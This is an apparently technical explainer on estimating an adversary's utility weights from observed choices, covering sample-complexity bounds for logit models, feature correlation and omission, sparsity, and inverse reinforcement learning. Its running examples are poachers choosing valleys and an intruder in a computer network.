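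- γ is 1/(2 + exp(−LB) + exp(LB)), where L is the greatest length of an option's feature vector.
- ‖v‖ is the covariance norm, √(vᵀ(W + λI)v), where I is the identity matrix.

With λ = 0, the covariance norm of the error is the root-mean-square error in the utility gaps of the recorded pairs. In the example with ten features, it equals the ordinary length of the error vector because W is the identity matrix. If some features hardly vary, the norm can be small even when the estimates of their weights are very inaccurate.

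The constant γ is the value of p·(1 − p) at a utility gap of LB and is meant to represent the least informative possible choice. However, two feature vectors of length L can differ by up to 2L, so the gap can reach 2LB, which Zhu and colleagues use in a later theorem. The number of choices needed for a given error is proportional to 1/γ², which grows exponentially with the largest possible gap.

| Largest utility gap, times β | γ | Choices needed, relative to even choices |
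|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 6 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 200 |
| 7.6 | 0.0005 | 250,000 |

The last row corresponds to the β of 7.6 measured in people, with utilities between 0 and 1.

A small error in the covariance norm doesn't guarantee good decisions either. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four options in which picking the option with the highest estimated utility gives an average loss of at least 0.1, however large N is. The estimate for a rarely compared option can be much too high, which leads the decision-maker to pick it. They avoid this by rating each option by its lowest utility across all the weights the bound allows. The loss then shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. A defender could similarly rate each defence by its payoff under the least favourable weights.

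### When the exponential factor is real

The factor 1/γ² is so large because the bound assumes that every recorded choice has the largest possible gap. Most records also contain choices with small gaps, which are far more informative.

Chen and Mazumdar (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Estimator and Improved Error Rate for the MLE*, determined the best possible error for normally distributed feature differences. For a weight vector of length R ≥ 1, and with N at least of the order of R·d, it is of the order of

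√(R·d/N) + √(R³/N).

The utility gap has a standard deviation of R in this setting, so only about one pair in R is close enough to a tie for the choice to be uncertain. This is why the first term has a factor of R. That term measures the error in the direction of the weight vector, meaning the relative sizes of the weights, and the second term measures the error in its length. Near-ties provide little information about the length because the two valleys hardly differ in the combination of features that the poacher cares about.

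When R is large, doubling it therefore requires about eight times as many choices for the same absolute error, which is far less than an exponential increase. The relative sizes of the weights become easier to learn as R grows, with an error of order √(d/(R·N)). Once the estimate reliably exists, the length of the weight vector doesn't affect how well it predicts choices. Chardon and colleagues prove that the average loss in log-likelihood per new choice, compared with knowing the true weights, is then at most of order (d + ln(1/δ))/N.

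For some kinds of features, the number of choices needed does grow exponentially. Suppose the poacher cares about a single yes-or-no feature, such as whether a valley has a river, and the rangers only see him choose between a valley with one and a valley without. If the gap is 8, he picks the valley without a river only about once in 3,000 choices. Chardon and colleagues show that this problem can occur even with thin-tailed features. If the poacher's preferences are spread over many independent yes-or-no features, the estimate can behave much as it does with normally distributed ones, because the gaps then take many values, including small ones.

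Li and Xu drop the assumption of random features and allow any fixed set of pairs that identifies the weights. They prove that the squared error of the maximum likelihood estimate is at most of the order of tr(J⁻¹)·ln(d)/N, which is the Cramér–Rao limit apart from the logarithm. This bound no longer contains the exponential factor, and the rangers do not have to fix B in advance. But the bound holds only if N grows at least as fast as d^1.5, and in some cases as d². The required N also still grows exponentially with the largest gap among the recorded pairs.

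Maximum likelihood also tends to overestimate the length of the weight vector, which has the same effect on predictions as overestimating β. Chen and Mazumdar give a formula for the leading term of this bias, which is about 3.5 percent for R = 1, ten features and 1,000 choices. They remove the bias by splitting the record into three parts and using the first to estimate the direction, the second to estimate the length, and the third to estimate a correction. In simulations with 6,000 to 96,000 choices and about 300 to 2,900 features, the corrected length was much more accurate.

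### Choices among more than two options

If the poacher picks valley c out of K, the log-likelihood of that choice is

θ·φ_c − ln Σ_j exp(θ·φ_j).

The gradient is the features of the valley he picked minus the average features of all K valleys, weighted by their choice probabilities. The Fisher information is the covariance matrix of the features under the same weighting, so a valley he almost never picks adds almost nothing to it.

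A longer list of options helps less than one might expect. Suppose the features vary independently between valleys with a variance of 1/2, so that the difference between two valleys again has a variance of 1. For nearly even choices, the Fisher information per choice is (1 − 1/K)/2 for each weight, and the expected squared error is

2d·K / ((K − 1)·N).

To reach an error of 0.2 with ten features, the rangers need to observe 1,000 choices between two valleys, 750 among three or about 560 among ten. Even with unlimited valleys, they would need 500.

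If the poacher ranked ten valleys from best to worst, each ranking would contain almost eight times as much information as his first choice alone, because it would also show which valley he would pick if the best were removed, and so on. For such rankings, Zhu and colleagues' bound for the full maximum likelihood estimate has the same form as before, with (d + ln(1/δ)) multiplied by K⁴ and γ replaced by exp(−4LB). They think the dependence on K is too pessimistic. Splitting each ranking into K·(K − 1)/2 pairs and treating these as separate choices removes the factor K⁴ from the bound, but the full estimate is more precise in large samples. Rangers cannot use these results directly because a snare only shows the poacher's first choice.

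### Learning to predict without learning the weights

All of these results rely on the logit formula. Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, study what a learner can guarantee for every distribution of pairs, with or without errors in the choices. They assume that the features lie between 0 and 1 and that the weights are non-negative and sum to 1. They distinguish between predicting which of two new options has the higher utility and recovering the weights.

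If the opponent never errs, prediction is easy. The number of observed choices needed to predict at least a share 1 − ε of new pairs correctly is of the order of

(d + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

For ten weights and ε = δ = 0.05, this comes to 260, up to a constant. The number grows with 1/ε rather than 1/ε² because a single contradiction eliminates a candidate set of weights. A candidate that mispredicts more than a fraction ε of pairs fits all N observations with probability at most (1 − ε)^N. The new pairs must come from the same distribution as the recorded ones, so the guarantee no longer holds when the rangers change their patrols.

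The same record may contain no information about the weights. In the counterexample of Ge and colleagues, one option in every pair is better in every feature. For example, if one valley always has more animals and fewer patrols, a poacher who cares only about animals and one who cares only about avoiding patrols will both pick it every time. Their weight vectors, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are √2 apart, so any estimate is at least 0.7 away from one of them, no matter how many nights are observed.

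A ranger service that moves its patrols to the valley with more animals creates a trade-off between animals and patrols that the record never contained, so it can't predict what the poacher will do next, even though it predicted every past choice correctly. A poacher who follows quantal response would reveal his weights even here, through how often he picks the better valley, as long as the size of the differences between the valleys varies.

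The second impossibility result concerns prediction when the opponent makes errors. Ge and colleagues consider a distribution that always produces the same pair of options, which are so nearly tied that the opponent picks the better one with a probability of at most 1/2 + exp(−1/ε). The learner only has to determine which option is better, but it must do so from this tiny bias in the opponent's choices. They conclude that it needs at least on the order of exp(1/ε) observations, or about 485 million for ε = 0.05. The bound is exponential because of how close they make the tie. A closer tie would require even more observations, so no finite number is enough for every distribution. They also show that a polynomial number is enough if near-ties are sufficiently rare and the features are sufficiently spread out.

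Near-ties hardly matter to a defender whose opponent will keep making the same errors. If a poacher values two valleys almost equally, rangers can predict that he will visit each half the time and be almost exactly right without knowing which he slightly prefers. The poacher loses almost nothing by picking the worse one.

They matter more if the opponent's choices become less erratic. Suppose the poacher chose erratically while he was new to the park and now always picks his best option. At the coverage (0.4, 0.6, 0), he is indifferent between A and B, but an attack succeeds 60 percent of the time at A and only 40 percent at B. If the rangers expect him to attack B and he attacks A, he is no worse off, but his chance of success is 20 percentage points higher than they expected. Such ties are common because the best defence against a best-responding opponent often makes him indifferent between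 targets. The rangers can protect themselves by shifting a little coverage from B to A. At (0.42, 0.58, 0), B is worth 0.1 more to the poacher than A, and his attacks there succeed 42 percent of the time.

### Choosing which pairs to observe

A learner that can choose the pairs avoids both impossibility results. If the opponent never errs, Ge and colleagues recover the weights by binary search. Each query offers a trade-off, such as more animals against more patrols, and the answer roughly halves the remaining range of one combination of weights. Coming within ε of the true weights takes on the order of d·ln(√d/ε) queries. Passive learning offers no guarantee for the weights when the opponent never errs.

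If the opponent errs, Ge and colleagues repeat each query and follow the majority. They prove that a polynomial number of queries is then enough for the logit model. Majority voting is wasteful, however, because it ignores the size of the majority. The table compares the methods for ten weights and an error of 0.2. The figures for maximum likelihood come from the large-sample formula and assume nearly even choices. Those for Ge and colleagues follow from the steps of their algorithms, with δ = 0.05 for the majority votes.

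| Opponent | Pairs | Method | Choices needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never errs | chosen | binary search | 36 |
| Logit | random, features uniform between 0 and 1 | maximum likelihood | about 6,000 |
| Logit | chosen, features only 0 or 1 | maximum likelihood | about 1,000 |
| Logit | chosen | binary search with majority votes | up to 3.4 million |

The huge advantage of binary search disappears once the opponent makes errors. In the logit model, N grows in proportion to 1/ε² whether or not the defender chooses the pairs. The possible gain from choosing them also has a limit. Let S be the average squared length of the feature differences. Since p·(1 − p) is at most 1/4, the diagonal entries of J add up to at most S/4. For a given total, tr(J⁻¹) is smallest when J is a multiple of the identity matrix, so the expected squared error of an unbiased estimate is at least

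4d² / (S·N).

In the example with ten uncorrelated features of variance 1, S equals d, and random pairs already reach this limit of 4d/N. A defender gains from choosing the pairs only if it can create larger contrasts than would occur naturally, or separate features that would otherwise vary together.

Defenders also have less freedom than this theory assumes. Ge and colleagues let the learner construct options with any features, whereas rangers can change the coverage of a valley but not its animals or its distance from the road.

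Choosing each pair based on earlier answers also makes the observations dependent, whereas the usual proofs require independence. Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026), in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, address this problem for ranking items such as school essays, where each item has its own quality score and no features. They prove that their estimates still converge to the true scores if some of the pairs are picked at random. In their simulations with low or moderate noise, asking about the pairs with the most uncertain outcomes gave the most accurate rankings. At the highest noise level, choosing pairs for the largest expected improvement in the separation between scores worked better.

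## How do the features change the number of observations needed?

The error formula 4d/N assumes that the features vary independently. In most parks they don't, because rangers patrol where the animals are. Correlated features make some combinations of the weights easy to estimate and others very hard. The number of observations a defender needs therefore depends on which combination it wants to use.

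### Two correlated features

Suppose the rangers record each valley's animal density and patrol coverage, scaled so that the difference between two valleys has a variance of 1 in each feature. If the two differences have a correlation of 0.9, their covariance matrix W has rows (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1), and its eigenvalues are 1.9 and 0.1. The differences have a variance of 1.9 along the direction in which both features rise together, but only 0.1 along the direction in which one rises while the other falls.

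When choices are nearly even, the Fisher information J is W/4, so an estimate along a unit eigenvector of W with eigenvalue λ has variance 4/(Nλ). Here θ₁ is the weight on animals and θ₂ is the weight on coverage. A standard error of 0.1 requires the following numbers of choices.

| Combination of weights | Correlation 0.9 | Uncorrelated |
|---|---|---|
| (θ₁ + θ₂)/√2 | 210 | 400 |
| θ₁ or θ₂ alone | 2,100 | 400 |
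| (θ₁ − θ₂)/√2 | 4,000 | 400 |

Dividing by √2 gives each combination a length of 1. The plain difference θ₁ − θ₂ takes 8,000 choices instead of 800. This difference separates a poacher who loves animals and fears patrols from one who cares little about either.

*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) attributes the loss to how rarely the two features disagree. For normally distributed differences, the share of pairs in which the features favour different options is 1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π, where ρ here is the correlation. This share is 50 percent for uncorrelated features and 14 percent for a correlation of 0.9. When the correlation is high, the estimated relative size of the weights depends on a small part of the record, so a few unusual choices can change it a lot.

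Correlation between the features hardly worsens predictions as long as new pairs resemble the old ones. The expected squared error in the utility gap of a new pair is tr(W·J⁻¹)/N, which is 8/N for any correlation below 1. With 400 choices, the estimated gap is typically off by 0.14 and the predicted probability by 3.5 percentage points. The large error in θ₁ − θ₂ matters little because it affects only pairs in which the features disagree, and those are rare.

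### When the defender changes its patrols

The hidden error appears once the rangers stop patrolling where the animals are. Suppose one valley has one unit more animals and one unit more coverage than another. After 400 choices, the rangers can estimate the utility gap between the two with a standard error of 0.10. If they move patrols so that the valley with more animals has one unit less coverage than the other, the standard error for the new gap is 0.45.

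Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, give a general rule for such changes. If J_old and J_new are the Fisher information per choice under the old and the new conditions, the loss in log-likelihood on new choices is of the order of

tr(J_new·J_old⁻¹) / N.

In the example, the trace is 2 while conditions stay the same. It rises to 10.5 if the new patrols are uncorrelated with animal density, and to 19 if the correlation becomes −0.9. To predict equally well after the change, the rangers therefore need about five times as many old observations in the first case and about ten times as many in the second. If the choice model is correct, no other method that uses only the old data can do better by more than a constant factor.

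The rangers can substantially reduce the number of observations they need if they plan ahead. If they had set coverage independently of animal density on a tenth of the nights, the overall correlation would have been 0.81 and the smaller eigenvalue 0.19. The weak direction would then have required about 2,100 choices instead of 4,000.

### Pairs that rarely occur

Correlation can also arise because the record contains few informative pairs. Suppose the poacher faces only two pairs of valleys. In the common pair, the valley with more animals also has more coverage, so the feature difference is (1, 1). In the rare pair, that valley has less coverage, so the difference is (1, −1). If the rare pair occurs once in 20 nights, the covariance matrix is the same as before, with a correlation of 0.9.

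Li and Xu measure this kind of unevenness by a coherence level μ, the largest value of xᵀW⁻¹x/d over all recorded feature differences x. This level is 1 when the pairs cover every direction equally, 10 when the rare pair appears on one night in 20, and N/2 when the rare pair appears on only one night out of N.

The rare pair can make the record separable in one direction. The rangers see it five times in 100 nights. If the poacher's choices are nearly even, the chance that he makes the same choice all five times is about 6 percent. When he does, θ₁ − θ₂ has no finite maximum likelihood estimate, although the other 95 nights still give one for θ₁ + θ₂. Firth's correction here amounts to adding half a choice to each option's count. It gives the rare pair an estimated utility gap of ln(5.5/0.5) ≈ 2.4, although five identical choices are also compatible with a gap of zero.

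Li and Xu prove that the estimate exists with high probability if N is at least of the order of

exp(3G)·μ·d^1.5,

apart from logarithmic factors, where G is the largest utility gap in the recorded pairs. They also prove a lower bound for the worst-estimated pair. Once N is large enough, every estimator has some true weights for which the squared error in the gap of a recorded pair is at least μ·d/N with a probability of at least 1/4. For the two pairs of valleys, this is 2/N if both occur equally often and 20/N if one occurs once in 20 nights. Their lower bound for the average loss in log-likelihood over the recorded pairs does not have this dependence. For a fixed G it is of the order of d/N once N is large enough.

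### Why a weak direction does not delay everything

Earlier proofs often bounded the squared error of the weights by d times the largest eigenvalue of J⁻¹, divided by N. This treats every direction as being as hard to estimate as the hardest one. Suppose there are 50 weights, and the features have a variance of 1 in 49 directions and 1/49 in the last. The bound is proportional to 50 × 49 = 2,450, but the true total squared error is proportional to 49 + 49 = 98.

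Li and Xu therefore use the effective rank,

r = tr(J⁻¹) / (largest eigenvalue of J⁻¹),

which lies between 1 and d. It is about 2 in this example and 1.05 in the example with two correlated features. It determines how large N must be before the squared error of the estimate comes close to tr(J⁻¹)/N, apart from a logarithm. The estimate also has a bias and other errors that shrink faster, in proportion to 1/N. Their square is at most of the order of

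(largest eigenvalue of J⁻¹)·exp(G)·μ·d² / N².

Dividing this by tr(J⁻¹)/N gives exp(G)·μ·d²/(r·N). The smallest eigenvalue of J cancels, apart from its effect on r, because a small value enlarges both kinds of error. The extra errors become unimportant once N exceeds about exp(G)·μ·d²/r and also meets the requirements for the estimate to exist.

Raising the correlation of two normally distributed features from 0.9 to 0.99 therefore means that estimating the weak direction to a given precision takes ten times as many observations, but it hardly changes the N at which the error formula becomes reliable. The coherence level does not change, because invertible linear transformations of the features do not affect it. But if the correlation rises because informative pairs have become rarer, μ rises too, and the rangers need more data before they can rely on the formula.

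In simulations with 50 weights and one weak direction, the maximum likelihood estimate almost always existed by 350 choices, but its error came close to the Cramér–Rao limit only at about 1,650. Li and Xu found a similar delay in a simulation with 24 weights, based on a survey in which university employees compared flights by price, emissions, airport and number of stops. The estimate nearly always existed by 192 choices, but its error was still well above the limit. The largest gap G in that simulation was 3, which makes the factor exp(3G) alone about 8,100, so the existence theorem is very pessimistic. However, Li and Xu chose their pairs to keep μ below 2, and the choices recorded in a ranger's logbook would rarely meet that condition.

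### Counting the possible response functions

The number of observations also depends on how freely the attacker's response can vary. Sinha and colleagues compare three classes of response functions by how many attacks a learner needs to come within α of the best function in the class, measured by the expected loss in log-likelihood per attack. Their proof uses covering numbers and works as follows:

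1. Take one candidate function. Its average loss over N recorded attacks differs from its expected loss by more than α with a probability that shrinks like exp(−c·N·α²), where c depends on the range of the utilities.
2. With K candidates, the probability that any of them is off by this much is at most K times as large. Keeping it below δ takes a number of attacks proportional to ln(K/δ)/α².
3. A class with infinitely many functions needs a cover, which is a finite list such that every function in the class is close to one on the list. Similar utilities lead to similar losses, so K can be the length of the list.

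The number of attacks therefore grows with the logarithm of the list's length. For a model with three weights shared by all n targets, the learner can divide each weight's range into steps proportional to α/n. This gives about (n/α)³ combinations, whose logarithm grows like ln(n/α). If the targets share one slope but each has its own constant, the learner must divide n numbers into steps, and the logarithm grows like n·ln(n/α).

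The most flexible class contains all Lipschitz responses, in which a target's utility can depend on the coverage of every target in any way that never changes faster than a fixed rate. The learner must divide the space of coverages into about (n/α)ⁿ cells with sides proportional to α/n. The utility can go up or down from one cell to the next, so the number of possible functions grows exponentially with the number of cells. The logarithm of the number of functions is therefore proportional to the number of cells, and summing over the n targets gives n·(n/α)ⁿ = n^(n+1)/αⁿ.

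The table shows these terms for α = 0.1. Each must still be multiplied by 1/α² and a large constant.

| Response functions | Term | n = 3 | n = 10 | n = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three shared weights | ln(n/α) | 3.4 | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Shared slope, own constants | n·ln(n/α) | 10 | 46 | 2,400 |
| Any Lipschitz response | n^(n+1)/αⁿ | 81,000 | 10²¹ | 10¹⁰⁴⁶ |

Giving every target its own slope as well, as in the park, adds only a further logarithm inside the logarithm.

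With the constants from the proof, even the middle row gives numbers too large to use for planning. If utilities relative to a reference target can range from −5 to 5, three targets would require almost 200 million attacks for α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. The large-sample loss for a correct logit model is about d/(2N), which suggests that a few dozen attacks would be enough. The covering argument gives a much larger number partly because it does not assume that the attacker follows any function in the class.

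A flexible model can still be worth the extra observations it needs. Sinha and colleagues simulated attackers who responded to the square of the coverage, while the parametric model assumed a linear response. The more flexible Lipschitz method performed poorly with one or five samples but beat the parametric model with 500 or more.

### Utilities that are not linear in the coverage

The exponent in the last row is huge because each target's utility can depend on the coverage of all the others. If it depends only on the target's own coverage, the learner has to divide a line instead of an n-dimensional space, and the same argument gives n²/α observations. For ten targets and α = 0.1, that is 1,000 observations instead of 10²¹.

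Haghtalab and colleagues make this assumption and ask how many different coverages the defender needs. If each utility is a polynomial of degree k, 2k + 1 coverages are enough. A polynomial of degree k is determined by its values at k + 1 points, but the rangers observe only differences from a reference target. They therefore hold the coverage of C fixed while they vary the others k + 1 times, which gives the utilities of A and B up to a constant. They then hold A fixed and vary C. One coverage can belong to both series, as in this plan for k = 2:

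| Coverage (A, B, C) | Used to learn |
|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.7, 0.2) | A and B |
| (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) | A and B |
| (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | A, B and C |
| (0.5, 0.15, 0.35) | C |
| (0.5, 0, 0.5) | C |

Historical records will rarely contain coverages that match this exactly, so the method suits defenders who can choose their patrols. Haghtalab and colleagues note that exact matches are not strictly necessary but keep the solution stable when the observed frequencies contain errors.

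The number of attacks needed under each coverage is of the order of

k²·ln(n/δ) / (ρ·ε²·ν^(2k)),

where ρ is again the smallest choice probability and ν is the smallest difference between the coverages that a series compares. For ν = 0.2, moving from degree 1 to degree 2 multiplies the number by 100, and moving from 2 to 3 multiplies it by another 56.

For utilities that are merely Lipschitz, with a maximum slope of L, Haghtalab and colleagues approximate each utility by a polynomial of degree 12L/ε. The number of coverages is then only of the order of L/ε. But for L = 3 and ε = 0.1, the degree is 360 and ν can be at most 1/360, so the factor 1/ν^(2k) alone exceeds 10¹⁸⁴⁰. They consider this result more theoretical than practical.

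The number of observations becomes so large because the method fits a polynomial of such a high degree. If the rangers can move each target's coverage through its whole range, they can measure utilities at about 30 evenly spaced values and use the nearest measurement for values in between. With L = 3, the spacing adds an error of at most 0.05, and the number of attacks they need to observe at each coverage grows only with 1/(ρ·ε²).

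Li and Xu describe a related approach that keeps the model linear in its weights. They divide a feature's range into intervals and give the utility a separate slope in each. For example, the rangers could divide coverage into four intervals, which replaces one weight with four. The usual d/N rate then applies, but the utility curve can bend only at the boundaries between intervals.

### When only a few features matter

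A defender often has many candidate features and expects most of them to be irrelevant. If only s of the d weights differ from zero, the defender can exploit this even without knowing which ones they are. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, proved that the best possible squared error in the recorded utility gaps is then of the order of

s·ln(d/s) / N

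instead of d/N. With 5 relevant features out of 100, s·ln(d/s) is 15. With 5 out of 1,000 it is 26, so the tenfold increase in candidates less than doubles the number of choices needed. The logarithm again comes from counting, because the number of ways to pick s features out of d has a logarithm of about s·ln(d/s).

Fitting the model separately for every set of s features and keeping the best fit reaches this rate, but choosing 5 features out of 100 this way takes about 75 million fits. The practical alternative is to maximise the log-likelihood minus a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, which sets many weights to exactly zero. Yao and colleagues show that if the features are not too strongly correlated, the squared error of this method is of the order of s·ln(d)/N, which is nearly as good. Otherwise, their bound on the squared error is only of the order of √(s·ln(d)/N),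 and halving it takes four times as many choices instead of twice as many. A correlation above 0.5 between two features of variance 1 is enough to violate their condition.

For a defender, this is a serious restriction. In the earlier example where coverage was always a third of the reward, the data determined only that w₁/3 + w₂ = 1. The true poacher had w₁ = −3 and w₂ = 2, whose absolute values add up to 5. The penalty is smallest at w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1, which add up to 1, so the rangers would conclude that the poacher ignores patrols. Putting both features on the same scale does not help, because a solution with the smallest penalty still never combines a positive weight on animals with a negative weight on patrols.

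The evidence that preferences are sparse comes from settings far from poaching. *High-dimensional Regret Minimization* (2025) reports a survey in which 30 people named the attributes they considered when comparing cars, houses and basketball players. Most named only a few. For cars, 12 of the 30 named exactly 3 of the 57 attributes. But people may not know or report everything that influences them. Yao and colleagues applied the penalty to human comparisons of chatbot answers, with 2,048 features taken from a language model, and it raised prediction accuracy by at least 3 percent. The estimate used about 4.5 percent of the features with 800 comparisons and 7.5 percent with 3,200, which suggests that many more features matter a little.

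### Leaving out a feature that matters

Irrelevant features only add variance, which shrinks as the record grows. Leaving out a relevant feature causes a bias that does not shrink. Suppose a poacher has a weight of 0.8 on animal density and −0.5 on coverage, with the correlation of 0.9 from before, but the rangers have no animal counts. For nearly even choices, their estimate of the weight on coverage approaches

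−0.5 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.22.

The rangers would conclude that patrols attract poachers. The standard error is 0.10 with 400 choices and 0.01 with 40,000, so more data only makes the rangers more confident in the wrong sign.

Leaving out a feature can still be the better choice when the record is short. With 400 choices, including animal density removes the bias but raises the standard error of the weight on coverage from 0.10 to 0.23. Leaving it out gives a smaller expected squared error if the weight on animals is below 0.23 in absolute value. With 40,000 choices, this threshold falls to 0.023. In both cases, the threshold equals the standard error the rangers would have had for the weight on animals if they had included it.

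Omitting a feature makes the poacher's choices look more random, even if that feature is uncorrelated with the recorded ones. This shrinks all the estimated weights, much as a lower β would, but leaves their relative sizes roughly correct. If the omitted part of the utility gap has a standard deviation of 1, the estimated weights are about 14 percent too small.

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) found a similar limit in simulated robot tasks. When tested under changed conditions, standard methods improved only slightly with more comparisons, which the paper attributes to their relying on features that were only correlated with the relevant ones. Its own method kept improving because people also gave reasons for their preferences, but rangers can seldom ask poachers for their reasons.

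Reweighting old observations to resemble the new conditions does not solve this problem. Ge, Tang and colleagues show that this can be the best approach when the choice model is wrong, for example when it treats a curved effect as linear. But their analysis assumes that the probability of a choice, given the recorded features, stays the same. That assumption fails if animal density is not recorded, because moving the patrols then changes how the poacher appears to respond to coverage.

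Randomising patrols helps because it makes coverage independent of every other feature, whether or not the rangers have recorded it. A separate constant for each target also helps because it accounts for every fixed feature of a place, such as its terrain or its usual number of animals. In a park of 300 cells, using these constants replaces a handful of shared weights with about 300, so the rangers need roughly a hundred times as many observations. They must also have varied the coverage of each cell over time.

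## How does inverse reinforcement learning handle an opponent that acts over many steps?

In the examples so far, the poacher chose only one valley each night. An intruder in a computer network takes many actions in a row, and some make sense only because of what they allow later. For example, the intruder may break into a file server only to get the files. Inverse reinforcement learning accounts for this by including expected later rewards in the value of each action.

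The standard model is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each action in each state. A policy gives the probability that the opponent picks each action in each state. Many models add a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and the opponent multiplies a reward by γ for each step it must wait.

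For example, an intruder who controls a workstation can leave the network or break into the file server. At the file server, the intruder can copy the files and leave, or leave without them. The intruder's reward is a weighted sum of two features, with a weight of 2 on copying the files and −1 on the alarm that the break-in sets off.

A record of attacks shows the opponent's policy. But Rucker, Adams and colleagues (2021) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Strategy Identification* that an old policy may stop being optimal when the environment changes, so the defender also wants to know the opponent's reward.

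### Treating a whole attack as one choice

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, applies the linear choice model to trajectories. A trajectory is a complete sequence of states and actions, and each of its features is summed over the steps. If only the intruder's choices are random, a trajectory's probability is proportional to exp(total reward), with β = 1 and no discounting.

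| Trajectory | Files | Alarms | Total reward | exp(reward) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave at once | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Break in, then leave | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Break in, then copy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.67 |

Quantal response at each step gives the same probabilities if the intruder adds the value of the next state to each action's utility. The value of a state is the logarithm of the sum of exp(utility) over its actions. At the file server this is ln(exp(2) + exp(0)) ≈ 2.13, and the intruder copies the files 88 percent of the time. Breaking in is therefore worth −1 + 2.13 = 1.13, compared with 0 for leaving, so the intruder breaks in 76 percent of the time. Multiplying 0.76 by 0.88 gives the 0.67 in the table.

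Working backwards like this greatly reduces the calculation. With 8 actions and 18 steps, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁶ possible action sequences. If the network has 16 states, the backward calculation needs only 16 × 18 × 8 = 2,304 action values.

The defender can estimate the weights in the same way as for a choice among many valleys, with trajectories in place of valleys. The gradient of the log-likelihood is again the observed features minus the feature expectations, which are the average features that the weights θ predict.

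Suppose the defender has logs of 100 intrusions. The intruder left at once in 40, broke in and left in 10, and copied the files in 50. The observed averages are 0.5 for files and 0.6 for alarms, but the weights (2, −1) predict 0.67 and 0.76. The gradient is about (−0.17, −0.16), so the defender lowers both weights a little. Repeating this step until the predicted averages match the observed ones gives weights of about 1.61 and −1.39.

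Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain why it makes sense to look for a policy that matches the opponent's average features. If the true reward is linear in the features, any such policy earns the same average reward as the opponent's, whatever the true weights are. Many policies can match these averages, so the method picks the one with the highest entropy, as Waugh and colleagues do for games.

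### When luck decides the next state

The trajectory formula gives strange results when tools can fail, as hackers' tools often do. Suppose an intruder can either leave or run an exploit that is equally likely to open an archive worth 3 or to expose the intruder's tools, a loss of 3. The exploit is worth 0 on average, the same as leaving, so a quantal response intruder would run it half of the time.

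The original formula multiplies exp(total reward) by the probability of the random events in the trajectory. The two trajectories with the exploit have a combined weight of ½·exp(3) + ½·exp(−3) ≈ 10.07, and leaving has a weight of 1, so the formula predicts that the intruder runs the exploit 91 percent of the time. It also predicts that 99.8 percent of those attempts succeed, although the true rate is 50 percent, because it treats the random outcome as if the intruder could influence it.

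This error also distorts the estimated preferences. If intruders ran the exploit half the time and it worked half the time, a defender using this formula would estimate the stakes at zero, because any higher stakes would predict more frequent use and more success.

Ziebart later solved the problem with causal entropy, which counts only the randomness in the opponent's actions, given what the opponent knows when it acts. Gleave and Toyer show that ordinary entropy also counts the randomness of the environment and so favours actions with uncertain, possibly risky outcomes. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls this extra entropy "bonus entropy". In the causal version, the utility of an action is its immediate reward plus γ times the average value of the next state. The weights still change in the direction of observed minus predicted features.

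*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) extends the causal version to agents who respond to the behaviour of a large population.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

When an opponent acts over many steps, the defender cannot see whether an action rewards the opponent immediately or later, an ambiguity that single choices do not have. The table compares the original intruder, a thief, with a thrill-seeker who enjoys breaking in and hates leaving empty-handed.

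| Action | Thief's reward | Thrill-seeker's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the workstation | 0 | 0 |
| Break into the file server | −1 | 0 |
| Copy the files | 2 | 1 |
| Leave the file server without them | 0 | −1 |

For both intruders, leaving at once is worth 0, breaking in and leaving is worth −1, and breaking in and copying is worth 1. Their attacks therefore look exactly alike, no matter how many the defender records.

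The difference between their rewards is an example of potential-based shaping, which gives each state s a number Υ(s), called its potential, and adds γ·Υ(next state) − Υ(present state) to the reward at every step. Here the potential is 1 at the file server and 0 elsewhere. Over a trajectory, these additions cancel except for the potential of the first state. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that this kind of shaping leaves optimal behaviour unchanged.

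Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) showed in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that, under quantal response, exactly one reward function fits any given combination of observed policy and state values. With n states and k actions, the reward function consists of n·k numbers, but the policy supplies only n·(k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n undetermined. In the example, the defender needs four rewards but can observe only two probability ratios, one at each machine.

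The ambiguity matters when the defender changes the network. If a new filter throws out the intruder in half of all break-in attempts, an attempt is worth −1 + 2.13/2 = 0.06 to the thief and 0 + 1.13/2 = 0.56 to the thrill-seeker. The thief will attempt a break-in during 52 percent of intrusions, and the thrill-seeker during 64 percent.

Observing this response resolves the ambiguity. For the thief, the log ratio between breaking in and leaving falls from 1.13 to 0.06. This drop of 1.06 is half the value of the file server, so the value is 2.13. The defender also knows from the thief's choice frequencies at the file server that copying is worth 2 more than leaving. Only rewards of 2 for copying and 0 for leaving satisfy both conditions. The rewards at the workstation are still known only up to a constant added to both actions.

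Cao and colleagues prove the general result that a defender who knows the opponent's policy under two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, can identify the opponent's reward up to a constant. Defenders can't set an opponent's discount factor, but randomly ending half of the break-ins has the same effect here as halving it.

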